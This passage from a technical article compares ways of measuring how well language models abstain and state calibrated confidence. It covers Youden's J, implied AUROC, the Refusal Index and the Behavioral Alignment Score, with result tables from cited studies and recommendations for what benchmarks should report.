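| Without principles | 68% | 0.38 | 89% | 51% | 0.80 |
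| Without stated confidence | 25% | 0.30 | 42% | 12% | 0.76 |

Removing any of the three parts lowered J, and Zong and colleagues conclude that all three help the model abstain on its errors. But J depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. In the opening example, J is 0.40 for both versions. It would be 0.48 with a threshold halfway between theirs, and 0.20 with one so low that the model gave 98% of its right answers.

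The implied AUROC suggests instead that the payoffs and the principles made GPT-5 mini more cautious without changing how well it told its right answers from its wrong ones. The only change that seems to have improved this ability was asking for a confidence, and the difference is modest. More caution can still be useful, since it reduced the error rate among the answers the model gave from 43% without payoffs to 36% with them.

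J is a fairer measure when two methods answer the same share of questions. Zong and colleagues used it this way to compare the model's own decisions under the full prompt with a simple outside rule that accepted the answers with the highest stated confidence.

| | J, model's own decisions | J, threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.444 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.380 | 0.328 |
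| Llama 3 8B | 0.490 | 0.275 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% over the outside rule, which is the mean of an 8% fall for GPT-5 mini, a 16% rise for Gemini and a 78% rise for Llama. GPT-5 mini would have done slightly better if a program had used its stated confidence to decide whether to answer. Llama's choices about when to abstain seem to contain information that its stated confidence lacks.

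A forced guess is an imperfect substitute for the answer a model would have given unprompted, because the model has just abstained. Forced guesses alone also can't assess abstention on the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, since every forced answer to them is wrong. The test must also include answerable questions, to show how many right answers the model gives up by abstaining.

### Changing the payoffs

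If a researcher states several payoffs and forces an answer after each abstention, each payoff gives a point on the model's ROC curve. Points that imply the same AUROC suggest that only the model's caution has changed.

Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with some extreme payoffs. They appear to have left the five principles out of these runs, since the first row below matches the results without them. The best threshold follows from the payoffs, as before.

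| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Best threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 90.0% | 51.9% | 0.81 |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 94.2% | 60.0% | 0.82 |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 90.6% | 52.6% | 0.81 |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 67.7% | 22.4% | 0.81 |

The implied AUROC hardly changes, so the four results lie close to a single curve. The payoffs changed how readily GPT-5 mini answered but had little effect on how well it recognized its errors.

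The model also changed its behaviour far too little. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made it answer only when it was almost certain, but it gave slightly more wrong answers. Raising the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect, but even when each "I don't know" earned 40 points, the model still answered more than 40% of the questions. A model can therefore score low at a high penalty even if it ranks its answers well, because it doesn't adjust its threshold.

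### The Refusal Index

The *Refusal Index* uses a forced-answer run and should stay the same when only a model's caution changes. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question, meaning abstaining for lack of knowledge, and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors.

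A single reply doesn't reveal either probability, so the researchers estimate the correlation indirectly. They run the test once with abstention allowed, then force the model to answer the questions it refused. This sorts the questions into four groups by whether the model refused and whether its answer was wrong. The researchers assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for the tendency to be wrong, which follow a bivariate normal distribution. The model refuses when the first score passes a cutoff and is wrong when the second passes another.

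The overall refusal and error rates determine the two cutoffs. The only unknown left is the correlation ρ between the hidden scores, and the researchers choose the value that makes the four observed counts most likely. The index is then

Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

For the opening example, this gives about 0.66 for the bold version and 0.65 for the cautious one, although their abstention rates are 26% and 66%.

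Pan and colleagues checked the index's stability by giving five models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusal on SimpleQA. The index's standard deviation across the prompts averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 22% for SimpleQA's F-score. The index also correlated strongly (0.85) with an AUROC they calculated from how often a model refused the same question in 100 attempts, a method that takes far more computation.

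They tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Two of them look almost identical in an ordinary results table:

| | Right | Refused | Accuracy when it answers | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5% | 74% | 20% | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5% | 71% | 17% | 0.15 |

The difference comes from the forced answers. GLM-4.5-Air must have had more right answers among the questions it refused, so its refusals lost more correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score, 0.52, and refused 85% and 93% of the questions. GPT-4.1 refused only 6% and scored 0.28. Accuracy explained about a quarter of the variation in the index between models.

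The evidence that the index measures a fixed trait of each model is weaker than the paper suggests. Across eight test settings, the agreement between the index's rankings of the models was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random rankings would get 0.25. The F-score's rankings agreed much more, at 0.90, but mostly because they follow accuracy. When the researchers removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate, agreement was 0.49 for the index and 0.39 for the F-score.

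The index also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to give a similarly stable result, and it is hard to estimate for a model that almost never refuses. One published value must be a mistake, because Gemma 3 12B's index of 0.25 lies outside its 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

### Scoring every threshold at once

In the *Behavioral Alignment Score* (BAS), Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (April 2026) use thresholds, rather than the model's own choice, to decide when to abstain. The model gives an answer and a confidence s for every question. A hypothetical user with threshold t accepts the answer if s is at least t, gains 1 point if it is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. BAS averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

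A right answer earns 1 point for every threshold up to s, which averages to s. For a wrong answer, the average comes from adding up the penalties over the same thresholds:

right answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

A model that always states 0% scores 0, and the highest possible score is 1. If a model states confidence s in an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected score is s + (1 − p)·ln(1 − s). This is highest when s = p, where the slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is zero.

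BAS penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence. A right answer at 1% confidence earns 0.01, almost a full point below the maximum, while a wrong answer at 99% scores −3.6. Suppose a model gets one of two questions right. Its BAS is −2.45 if it states 99.9% confidence on both, and about 0 if it states 0.1% on both. The Brier score is 0.50 in both cases because it treats the two kinds of error symmetrically.

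A wrong answer at 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which makes the worst score −8.2. A cap of 99.9% would make it −5.9. The BAS of a model that often states 100% confidence therefore depends partly on the cap.

They tested 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on SimpleQA, medical exam questions and competition mathematics. Every model had a positive BAS on the medical questions (0.39 to 0.76) and a negative one on SimpleQA (from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini). A negative score means that, averaged over all thresholds, users who relied on the stated confidence would have done better by ignoring the model.

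BAS can distinguish models that score similarly on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%), ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74). Llama's BAS was lower (−2.97, compared with −1.26 for Mistral) because it gave more wrong answers with confidence close to 100%.

How the researchers asked for confidence also made a large difference. When they asked Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and used the most probable one, its BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, while its accuracy and AURC changed little.

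Knowledge, ranking and calibration all affect BAS, so the score doesn't separate them. Wu and colleagues recalibrated the confidence scores with 1,000 labelled questions, which raised Llama's BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to 0.024. Almost all of that gain is possible without knowing which answers are wrong, since a model that is right 19.4% of the time and states 19.4% confidence in every answer would score 0.020. Recalibration stopped Llama's confidence from misleading users, but the recalibrated confidence was hardly more useful than knowing the model's overall accuracy.

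### What a benchmark should report

Four kinds of figure are enough to tell knowledge, ranking, caution and calibration apart.

| Figure | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Forced-answer accuracy | How much the model knows, and how many right and wrong answers it had to choose between |
| Shares of right and wrong answers at two or more stated penalties | How cautious the model is, and whether it responds to the cost of an error |
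| AUROC of a confidence score on the forced answers, with an interval | How well the model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones, whatever its threshold |
| ECE of the same score, with average confidence minus accuracy | Whether users can take the stated confidence at face value, and in which direction it is off |

The first two give a rough estimate of discrimination without confidence scores, as they did for GPT-5-mini. Measuring AUROC directly avoids the normality assumption and also works for models like o4-mini that almost never abstain. AUROC still can't show whether a model recognizes its own errors or only hard questions. Distinguishing the two would take several attempts at each question.

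A benchmark needs at least two penalties for wrong answers, because a single penalty can't show whether the model adjusts how often it abstains. A model that answers 74 of 100 questions at a penalty of 1 and 34 at a penalty of 3 is responding to the penalty. A model that answers 74 at both may rank its answers just as well, but someone else will have to set its threshold for abstaining.
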